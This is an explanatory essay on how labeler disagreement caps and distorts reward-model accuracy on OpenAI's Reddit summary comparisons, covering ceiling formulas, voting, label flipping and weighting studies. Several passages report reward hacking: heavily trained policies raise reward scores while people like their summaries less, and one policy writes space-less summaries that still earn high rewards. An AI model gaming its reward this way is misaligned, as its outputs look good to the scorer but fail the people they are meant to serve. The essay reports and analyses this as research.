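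The correction can also mislead when $e$ varies, because models tend to do better on pairs that people find easy. Suppose labelers are unanimous on half of all pairs and split 60–40 on the rest, so that the average $e$ is 20%. Suppose also that a model picks the majority's choice on every unanimous pair and on half of the others. It then follows the majority 75% of the time, and it also scores 75% against single labels. But putting that score and the average $e$ into the formula gives an estimate that the model follows the majority 92% of the time.

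Xu and colleagues make a weaker claim that requires less information. A model's accuracy against human labels is a lower bound on its accuracy against the true labels, as long as the model doesn't tend to repeat the annotators' mistakes. With two options, this condition means the model must be right on at least half of the items where the human label is wrong.

That condition is plausible if labelers make scattered mistakes, but less plausible if they share a bad habit. For example, a reward model trained on the choices of OpenAI's 2019 labelers could learn their preference for copied sentences and match their labels very well while picking summaries the researchers thought were worse.

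### Why majority labels allow higher scores

Some researchers collect several labels for each test pair and score models against the majority label. Voting removes some of the individual disagreement, so a model can score above the limit for single labels.

If every pair splits 83.2 to 16.8, a perfect model matches a single label with probability $q = 0.832$. It matches the majority of three labelers with probability $q^2(3-2q)$, or 92.5%, and the majority of five about 96% of the time. The gain from adding labelers depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. If pairs are either unanimous or evenly split, the limit stays at 72% with any odd number of labelers, because the majority on an evenly split pair is equally likely to favor either summary.

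*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example from a task with more than two possible grades. Four people and an AI judge graded the same 168 images. The paper measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a near miss less than a large disagreement. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. Against the four people's majority grade, the judge's kappa was 0.73.

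The judge agreed exactly with the majority 67.9% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. Much of that gap could come from the labels, because a majority of four is easier to match than one person's grade, so the two percentages don't show that the judge was 10 points better than a person. The kappas against individual people are the fairer comparison, and by that measure the judge was about level with a human grader.

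### Is the agreement rate itself an upper bound?

A lecture at UMass presents human agreement as an upper bound on machine performance and calls this "the conventional view". Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the idea to its source. They collected six explicit statements of it from papers on language processing. None of the six cited a source, and neither they nor a professional literature search service could find one.

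The six statements don't all make the same claim. Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance", which is easier to defend because noisy labels make it harder to tell a good system from a slightly better one. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim made a stronger claim, describing average agreement as an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. This is false whenever some pairs divide people unevenly.

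Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than their annotators' agreement. The median system score was 0.84 and the median agreement was 0.75. These cases refute the general claim, but some are weak evidence of how far a model can exceed agreement. Most systems were scored with F1, which combines the share of the right items a system finds with the share of its finds that are right. F1 and kappa are on different scales unless chance agreement is close to zero. In one of the six papers, the task was to detect lies in real trials. People do this only slightly better than chance, so their agreement was easy to exceed.

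Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measures for annotators and models. Each item had one numerical feature, and an annotator's chance of labeling the item positive rose with it along a logistic curve. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 items, each labeled by only one of two annotators. Most of OpenAI's comparisons also have a single label. Both annotators then labeled 100 test items.

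Over 100 repetitions, the annotators had an average F1 of 0.58 with each other, and the model had 0.67 with the annotators. These scores are roughly what would be expected from the ceiling formula. Both labels were equally common, so F1 should be close to accuracy here, and 58% agreement puts the ceiling between 58% and 70%.

Richie and colleagues then made the task more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varying how consistent their choices were, and hiding a second feature from the model. A model that always gave the more probable label, much as a reward model always picks the higher score, beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 settings. Different thresholds increased its lead because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

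The exception was a setting where the annotators were highly consistent, had identical thresholds, and relied substantially on the feature that was unavailable to the model. This helps explain why people believed for so long that human agreement limits model accuracy. Older models didn't capture much of what people noticed in a text, so their accuracy usually did fall below human agreement. Datasets with higher agreement also tend to produce higher model scores, which can make agreement look like a limit.

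The belief has had practical drawbacks. Richie and colleagues point to Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, who built a new dataset of word similarities in 2015, partly because models had already reached the agreement rate on the older ones. The older datasets might still have been useful for comparing better models.

### Recent papers that use agreement as a ceiling

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria for judging long research reports. At least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Its best model picked the preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs, and the paper concludes that ambiguous pairs account for most of the remaining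 errors.

But Lv and colleagues scored their model against the majority label rather than single experts' labels. With three votes per pair and 71.4% agreement, a perfect model could score between 71.4% and about 92%, so their model is between 6 and 26 points below its limit. The conclusion about ambiguous pairs is well supported only if the limit is close to 71.4%.

They also report that the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. With three votes per pair, this share follows directly from the agreement rate, so it adds no evidence about whether the disagreement comes from a few very divisive pairs or many slightly divisive ones. Telling these apart takes at least four votes on some pairs.

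*UrbanAlign* (2026) uses people's choices between pairs of street images, such as which place looks safer. It randomly splits the voters on each pair into two halves and treats the rate at which the halves' majority labels agree as the ceiling on model accuracy. For safety, the halves agreed 81.6% of the time and the model scored 81.8%, so the paper calls the category "fully solved within the noise margin".

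The earlier argument applies to groups too. Each half is a noisy estimate of what most people think, so a perfect model would match one half more often than the halves match each other. If all pairs were equally hard and there were no ties, it could match a half about 90% of the time. The model may be excellent at 81.8% and still have more to learn.

### The two ceilings in TASTE

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers ranked images from four AI image generators. The researchers scored models on how often they picked the panel's majority choice from a pair, and proposed two ceilings on this score, 74.1% and 76.7%.

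They describe the 74.1% as a leave-one-out ceiling, meaning how often one designer correctly predicts the majority of the other four. But their formula takes the majority's share of all five votes, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority they are supposed to predict. Five designers choosing at random would score about 69% by this formula, even though a random choice between two options can be predicted only 50% of the time.

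Leaving out the designer's own vote makes a large difference on close pairs. When the vote is 3–2, the other four designers are split 2–2 for each designer in the majority and 3–1 against each designer in the minority. If a tie counts as half a match, designers match the others only 30% of the time on these pairs.

| Vote | Share of pairs | Match, own vote counted | Match, own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
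| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The main result in *TASTE* is that the best model scored 61.1%, which Zhu and colleagues place 13 points below a single designer. Leaving the designer's own vote out of the panel nearly closes this gap. The comparison is approximate because the model had to match a panel of five and the designer a panel of four.

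Having only a few voters can distort other measures of disagreement too. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this problem in entropy, which measures how spread out the labels are, and notes that earlier work on annotator disagreement had not addressed it.

The 76.7% ceiling is based on the assumption that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right but can only guess on 3–2 pairs. However, even a 3–2 vote is weak evidence of what designers in general prefer. Suppose 70% of all designers would prefer one of two images. A panel of five would split 3–2 about 44% of the time, and the majority would favor the more popular image in 70% of those splits. A model that could identify the more popular image would therefore beat chance on these pairs. The best model in *TASTE* was right on 60.2% of 3–2 pairs, which is also better than chance.

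The assumption about 4–1 votes is off in the other direction. In the same example, about 7% of 4–1 votes would favor the less popular image, and a perfect model would get those wrong.

Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 78% on their data probably means that test labels have leaked into training. Their vote counts imply that two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect model could match the majority vote of five designers about 83% of the time, so a score of 80% would be a reason to check for a leak but not proof of one.

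## How close do reward models come to the limit?

OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler did. On the pairs with the best agreement data, its accuracy was roughly 6 to 10 percentage points below the limit. Some later models have scored higher, up to 77%, but on different test pairs. Test pairs from this dataset vary so much that most published figures can't be compared.

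### What more labels and larger models added

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points to validation accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. They describe the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data as beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human.

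Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so it added a little over 3 points of accuracy. Two doublings of model size would have added about as much. The gain from the later labels looks small given that the training set took thousands of hours of labeler time, but those labels also covered summaries from newer policies, and an average over the validation set may not show how much that helped.

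### How often the model matched people

The cleanest comparison between reward models and people uses pairs in which the same policy wrote both summaries. The table compares the 6.7B reward model's accuracy with the labelers' agreement with each other on the same kinds of pairs.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | Reward model and a labeler | Reward model and a group of labelers |
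|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, imitation-trained | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 72.5% ± 3.8 |
| 6.7B, imitation-trained | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 77.8% ± 10.0 |
| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 75.0% ± 9.8 |

In the first and third rows, the model agreed with labelers more often than the labelers agreed with each other. This is possible because many of the individual labelers' errors canceled out in training, while a second labeler makes new errors.

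Both leads could be due to chance, though. The first is 2.2 points with a combined standard error of 2.5, and the third is 1.9 points with a standard error above 6. The safest reading is that the model and a second labeler were about equally good at predicting a labeler's choice. A group of other labelers did somewhat better on the 1.3B pairs, at 74.4%.

The last two figures in the right-hand column are high, but their standard errors of 10 points imply that each is based on only about 20 comparisons.

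Some of the model's accuracy could come from very simple rules. Always choosing the longer summary matched labelers' choices 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the pairs. The 6.7B model was much more accurate than this rule on summaries from the imitation-trained policies, but only 6.5 points more accurate on pairs from the human-feedback policy. On those pairs, the 1.3B reward model, at 57.4%, was hardly better than the length rule.

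On the 1.3B pairs, the 6.7B model agreed with researchers 78.0% ± 3.9 of the time and with labelers 70.8% of the time. The researchers had probably judged easier pairs, since labelers also agreed with researchers more often than with each other. A single labeler agreed with researchers 77.7% of the time, so the model was again level with one labeler. Groups of labelers reached 84.4%.

The model also did well on news articles, which it had never trained on. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

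### How often was the model right?

The correction for label error turns the 70.8% into an estimate of how often the model picked the summary that most labelers would prefer. If labelers agree 68.6% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, a single label goes against the majority 19.5% of the time. The estimate is then

$$t = \frac{0.708 - 0.195}{1 - 2 \times 0.195} \approx 0.84$$

So the model would agree with the majority on about 84% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 81% for the second row of the table and 77% for the third, where the agreement rate is very uncertain.

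The group figures allow a rough check. A model that follows the majority 84% of the time should match the vote of three labelers about 77% of the time. The measured rate was 72.5% ± 3.8, slightly lower but within sampling error.

The estimate is less reliable if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose the ceiling is 77% and the model is about 6 points short. Picking the less popular summary lowers expected accuracy by 80 points on a pair that splits 90–10, but by only 20 points on one that splits 60–40. The same score could therefore come from serious mistakes on 8% of pairs or minor ones on 31%.

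If each doubling of model size adds 1.8 points, closing a gap of 6 to 10 points would take a model roughly 10 to 40 times larger. Closing it with more labels alone would take at least 3 million comparisons. Both figures are probably too low, because gains should shrink as accuracy approaches the limit.

*TripScore* (2025) applies a three-answer version of the same correction to a model that scores travel plans. The model's answers matched people's 60.3% of the time, or 68.9% after the correction. The corrected figure should be compared with 100%, because a perfect model would always give the right answer. *TripScore* instead divides it by 83.9%, its estimate of how often one person gives the right answer, and concludes that the model reaches 82% of the "human reliability ceiling". That 83.9% is a ceiling only on agreement with a single person.

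### Similar scores, different mistakes

A model can match people as often as they match each other and still judge summaries differently. OpenAI's own tests found several such differences.

In the test with edited summaries, the reward models judged the same kind of pairs as the labelers. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different results. The table lists how often the labelers and the reward models favored the edited version.

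| Edits | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, main text | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| All, appendix | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Made the summary shorter, main text | not given | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Made the summary shorter, appendix | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer, appendix | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

Over all edits, the 6.7B model favored the edited summary at a rate within 2 percentage points of the labelers' rate. When an edit shortened the summary, the model favored it 10 to 14 points less often than the labelers did. The overall gap is smaller because most edits added text, and the appendix averages imply that only about a quarter shortened the summary. With equal numbers of shortening and lengthening edits, the model would have favored the edit 78% of the time and the labelers 82%.

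Labelers also tend to prefer longer summaries. On ordinary pairs from the 6.7B imitation-trained policy, they chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time, and the reward model chose it 60.3% of the time. That difference could come from the labelers' own preference, because a model that always picks the majority's choice exaggerates any mild preference the majority has. But the labelers' preferences don't explain the model's bias against shortened edits. Most labelers preferred those edits, so an ideal model would probably have favored them more often than individual labelers did, whereas OpenAI's model favored them less often.

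The appendix also reports that the 6.7B model and a labeler made the same choice on 76.7% of edits. Both nearly always favor the edit, so they would agree about 74% of the time even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The model could therefore barely tell which edits a particular labeler would reject, though perhaps nobody could if most of those rejections were slips. The comparison is slightly inexact because the agreement figure leaves out choices that labelers marked as uncertain.

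Stiennon and colleagues print seven small edits to summaries, selected at random from those that changed the reward model's score by more than half a point. Six of the edits raised the score. One of these changed "a guy" to "my ex" and added 0.69, which doubles the predicted odds that a labeler prefers the summary. The seventh edit was to a summary about someone whose friend smashed their phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. A labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64.

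The team also built pairs in which one text was meant to be clearly better. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the better text higher.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's title | Random title from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Post's title | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
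| Poster's summary, r/tifu only | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Poster's summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |

According to the main text, the two reward models preferred the original summary to one with the roles reversed 92.9% and 97.2% of the time. This is a demanding test because the two summaries use almost the same words.

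The results for repeated titles are more worrying. The larger model scored the doubled title higher in 42% of cases, although repeating a title only adds length. It did much worse than the small model on this test, even though it was more accurate on ordinary comparisons.

The small model probably scores summaries ending in "What should I do?" too highly because of its training data. Most posts in the dataset are about relationship problems, and many ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a request is often better. On r/tifu, people tell embarrassing stories and usually aren't asking for anything, but the small model still seems to favor summaries that end with a request.

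These failures have little effect on ordinary accuracy because test pairs rarely contain doubled titles or pointless questions. They matter more when a policy trains against the reward model, because training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model and had labelers compare their summaries with the posters' own. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training labelers liked them less even as their scores kept rising.

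Huang and colleagues had a similar problem in two runs of their smallest policy. In one run, the policy began to write summaries with no spaces between the words, which received high rewards. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the summaries from these two runs to the posters' own less than 20% of the time.

### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues trained their reward models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They made one pass through the released training comparisons, used a single learning rate, and repeated each run with four random seeds. OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten seeds, and kept the model that did best on its development data.

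| Reward model | Reddit validation split | News articles | Lowest batch | Highest batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | 50.8% (batch 11) | 77.1% (batch 13) |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 58.8% (batch 14) | 75.7% (batch 17) |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 63.4% (batch 14) | 77.1% (batch 18) |

Overall, accuracy gains averaged about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's 1.8. As in OpenAI's tests, accuracy hardly fell on news articles.

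The 68.9% is only weak evidence that the reproduction came within a point or two of OpenAI's 69.7% and 70.8%. OpenAI's figures are for pairs from one policy at a time, while the released validation split mixes many kinds of pairs, some probably easier than OpenAI's and others harder.

The choice of test pairs can greatly change a reward model's measured accuracy, and even which model scores highest. The 6.9B model's accuracy varied by almost 14 points between batches, more than twice its lead over the 1B model on the whole split. On batch 13, the 1B model scored highest, with 77.1% against 74.5% for the 6.9B model.

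Huang and colleagues also compared the reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5. The 1B model agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time, the 2.8B model 72.6%, and the 6.9B model 76.7%. The two larger models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with people, possibly because GPT-3.5's choices are more consistent than those of a mixed group of labelers.

The 40% figure is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues take it to mean that the small model learned a different set of preferences, but a fault in the test could also explain it. If the figure is right, two reward models differed by only 4 points in accuracy against human labels but by more than 30 points in agreement with the same outside judge.

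### Small specialists against large general models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) tested more than 80 models, including chat models used as judges. One of its test sets has 9,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary data. The table compares some models' accuracy on this set with their accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of trick questions and subtly wrong answers. Random choice gives 50% on both.

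| Model | OpenAI's summary pairs | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-7B "Unified" reward model | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| PairRM | 71.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| ArmoRM, first in the overall ranking | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Tülu 2 70B, trained with direct preference optimization | 55.8% | 60.5% |

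The model that scored best on summaries did far worse than chance on Chat Hard, and got every pair wrong in two of that category's subsets. Its score on OpenAI's summaries therefore did not reflect a general ability to recognize the better of two texts.

Training data probably explains the order in the summary column. Lambert and colleagues note that PairRM had trained on the training half of OpenAI's comparisons, and the same is probably true of the DeBERTa model. PairRM has only 400 million parameters, yet it beat GPT-4 Turbo by 3 points. OpenAI had taught its labelers what to value in a summary. A model trained on tens of thousands of their choices could learn those criteria, along with any bad habits the labelers had, while GPT-4 Turbo had to apply its own standard.

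All of these models are now old. Today's much more capable general models would probably score higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but they would have the same disadvantage against a small model trained on these labelers' comparisons.

Lambert and colleagues write that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on older test sets such as OpenAI's. Their own results contradict this, because several models scored above 70% on the summary pairs. The 60 to 70% looks like a range of agreement rates, which are usually lower than the ceiling on accuracy. The score of a model that hasn't seen the test labels also gives an approximate lower bound on the ceiling. With 9,000 pairs, the standard error is only about half a point. The ceiling on these pairs is therefore at least about 76%, unless test labels leaked into the DeBERTa model's training.

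The 9,000 pairs are only about a tenth of the released validation data. Accuracy varies enough from batch to batch that an easier selection could account for the whole 8-point difference between the DeBERTa model and Huang and colleagues' 6.9B model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks use other material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. This drop reflects harder questions and doesn't show that the models would do worse on OpenAI's summaries.

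*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on human votes between chatbot answers. One agreed with the voters on 87.5% of math questions and 71 to 74% of other questions, while the other's agreement ranged from 57% to 71%. These figures don't show how accurate reward models are on summaries, because they cover only pairs with a clear winner and because math answers can be plainly right or wrong.

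*Text2Grad* (2025) reports 86% "alignment with human annotations" for a reward model that identifies which parts of a summary deserve praise or criticism. This is a different task from predicting one labeler's choice between two summaries. The data also differ: the paper used Reddit posts, but they come from SLF5K, a separate set of 5,000 posts with written feedback on summaries.

Other recent papers use OpenAI's posts or the models trained on them, but don't score a reward model against the labelers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) took Huang and colleagues' version of the data and used another reward model, Skywork, to label the winning summaries. Those labels contain no human disagreement, because the summary Skywork scores higher always wins. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) used an existing 2.8B reward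 model for these summaries to train a policy, and reported how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the originals.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used the DeBERTa model and GPT-4 as judges of finished policies. Both favored the paper's new method, but they ranked the two older methods it was meant to improve, PPO and ReMax, in opposite orders. With policies built on Pythia, the DeBERTa model gave PPO the higher win rate (65.8% to 62.7%), while GPT-4 gave ReMax the higher one (71.2% to 70.4%). With policies built on Llama 2, both rankings reversed, so the judges still disagreed. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the DeBERTa model, despite having the best score on OpenAI's summary pairs, was evidently not a reliable substitute for another judge when the policies were close.

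## Do filtering, voting or confidence weights make the labels more useful?

Labeler disagreement lowers the score that even a perfect model can reach on a test set. It does less harm in training data. Each label carries less information, so a model needs more of them, but with enough labels it usually still learns to prefer the summary that most people prefer.

If 70% of labelers prefer summary A to summary B, then 1,000 training labels for that pair will include about 700 for A and 300 for B. The reward model's loss on the pair is lowest when it predicts a 70% probability that a labeler prefers A, so it scores A higher than B by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The 300 labels for B reduce A's lead but don't reverse it. However many labels the model trains on, its preference for A will match only about 70% of new labels for the pair.

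Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a single pair in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. The model's prediction settled near 80% when 20% of the labels were wrong and near 60% when 40% were wrong, which is still on the correct side of 50%.

With only a few labels, the wrong summary can come out ahead by chance:

| Labels on the 70–30 pair | Chance that most of them favor A |
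|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 25 | 98% |

If labelers split 60–40 over a pair of summaries, a majority vote needs about 65 labels to have a 95% chance of picking the more popular summary, and about 270 if they split 55–45. Most of OpenAI's pairs have only one label. But a reward model also learns from similar pairs. If labelers reject made-up facts in hundreds of different summaries, the model can learn to score made-up facts lower, even though a few labelers missed an error.

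This works only if the mistakes are random, unlike the 2019 labelers' shared preference for copied sentences. A large model can also memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on the same comparisons and averaged their parameters to make one model. Each model had memorized corrupted labels differently, so averaging the parameters weakened the memorization. Averaging the models' scores instead did not have this benefit.

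### What happens when researchers flip labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels hurt performance on the Reddit task. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons as the truth. A smaller policy wrote eight summaries of each post, and they grouped the summaries into four pairs and labeled each pair with the reward model's choice. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model.

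When no more than 30% of the labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the policy's win rate against its untrained version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, and its win rate fell below half only when the labels were assigned by chance. The results were similar whether the errors were random or mostly on close pairs.

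Flipping a share $f$ of the labels at random multiplies the margin on every pair by $1-2f$. On close pairs, the number of labels needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to its square, so it rises by a factor of about $1/(1-2f)^2$, which suggests why the damage accelerates as $f$ grows.

| Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with none flipped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
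| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

If the accuracy ceiling for OpenAI's training comparisons is about 80%, a single label goes against the majority about 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues found fairly mild damage in that range.

Wang and colleagues flipped labels in the human data, so these errors added to the existing disagreement. They used each reward model to choose the best of 20 summaries from an imitation-trained policy, and GPT-5 compared the chosen summary with the policy's ordinary output. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chosen summary won.

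| Reward model | None flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, standard loss | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, corrected loss | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, standard loss | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, corrected loss | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

If 20% of the original labels went against the majority, flipping 40% of all labels would raise that share to 44%. With 40% flipped, the standard reward models still chose summaries that won well over half the time.

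The corrected loss limits the influence of any one label. For a pair in which the chosen summary leads by $\Delta$ points, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of labels assumed to be wrong. With $\eta = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, which keeps growing as the model's scores move further from the label. With $\eta = 20\%$ it never exceeds 1.39, so the model has little reason to fit a label that contradicts everything else it has learned.

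The correction assumes that one summary in every pair is truly better and that anyone who chose the other made a mistake. On the 70–30 pair, with $\eta$ set to 30%, it would push the model's prediction toward 100%. That is reasonable if the minority overlooked an error, but not if they valued something else.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect bad training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which used chatbot answers, flipping 10% of the labels lowered reward-model accuracy by only 0.9 points. The chosen answer's average lead over the rejected answer shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. This fits the 70–30 example, where dissenting labels reduce the lead long before they change the winner.

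### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on three

OpenAI found that voting made its labels cleaner. On training pairs with enough shared labels, one labeler matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched them 77% of the time. This is close to the most that three votes could add. If labelers and researchers had the same chance of preferring a given summary, and all pairs were equally hard, the majority would match a researcher about 78% of the time.

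Even so, OpenAI usually bought only one label per pair. A simplified problem shows why this makes sense. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often labelers choose the summary with some feature, such as a mention of the advice the poster wants. Count a vote for that summary as +1 and a vote against it as −1. With 72% agreement and a feature that has only a small effect, about 44% of the variance in votes comes from differences between pairs, and the other 56% from differences between the people judging the same pair. With $k$ votes on each of $n$ pairs, the variance of the average is

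$$\frac{1}{n}\left(0.44 + \frac{0.56}{k}\right).$$

Collecting more pairs reduces both terms, while collecting more votes per pair reduces only the second. With a budget of 60,000 labels, three votes on each of 20,000 pairs give an estimate only as precise as single votes on about 32,000 pairs, when the same budget would cover 60,000 pairs with single votes.

This is only a rough guide, because a reward model estimates something much more complicated than one average. OpenAI measured a gain of 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the data, and at that rate the difference would change accuracy by about 1 point.

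The choice between relabeling a pair and labeling a new one also depends on cost. A second label costs about as much as a label on a new pair, because the second labeler must also read the post, and a policy can write new pairs cheaply. Repeated labels would be better value if the texts were expensive.

When a comparison has several labels, a majority vote discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 result. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons of chatbot answers to test reward models trained on majority labels against models trained on every individual label. Accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with individual labels on one dataset, and 68.3% and 67.8% on another. Each dataset had 500 test pairs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

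### Dropping doubtful labels

OpenAI also tried dropping labels below each labeler's confidence threshold. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Dropping the labelers with the poorest agreement did not help either.

One possible reason is that low confidence often means the two summaries are close in quality. A model trained only on clear cases has few examples of choosing between two decent summaries, which it must do when it scores samples from a single policy. OpenAI had already fired the lowest-performing labelers, so the rest were probably good enough for their labels to be useful.

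Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement affects training with the amount of data fixed. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the pairs in OpenAI's data that several people had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a large T5 reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons.

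The model trained on the full spread of agreement levels had the highest accuracy, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the least accurate. The first model's lead over the one trained on a random sample is weak evidence that the spread helped, because the two training sets were similar and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as the experts and 0 means no relationship.

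| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap), for comparison | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The model trained on the most divisive pairs did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four qualities. The model trained on high-agreement pairs did best on factual consistency, perhaps because people readily agree about a summary when it has an obvious factual error. The model trained on pairs from the full range of agreement was better than the high-agreement model at coherence and relevance but much worse at consistency, so no single level of agreement was best for every quality.

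Gooding and Mansoor then trained a small policy against each reward model. The full-spread model again gave the best results and the low-agreement model the worst. But they scored the policies with ROUGE, which predicts human judgments poorly, so the result is weak evidence about summary quality.

These results fit OpenAI's. A close pair provides less information than an ordinary one, so a training set of only close pairs is poor. But dropping close pairs from a larger set without replacing them still loses information.

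Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 80% improved the policy, even though this removed more than half the data. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data.

However, the filter used score differences from the same reward model that defined the right answers. A real project can only estimate those differences, so this test was unusually favorable to filtering.

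### Weighting instead of dropping

A less drastic option is to keep every pair and give the doubtful ones less weight. If $p$ is the estimated probability that people prefer the chosen summary, a natural weight is $2p - 1$, the expected margin. A pair at 95% gets a weight of 0.9, a pair at 70% gets 0.4, and a pair at 50% gets 0.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used this weight on OpenAI's comparisons. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human labels and used it to relabel the other 70%. They then trained larger policies on the new labels with DPO, weighting each pair by the small model's confidence. The scores below show how often a reward model preferred the trained policy's summary to one from the same policy before DPO, averaged over four policy sizes.

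| Policies | Human labels | Earlier method, model labels without weights | Model labels with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B to 13B | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

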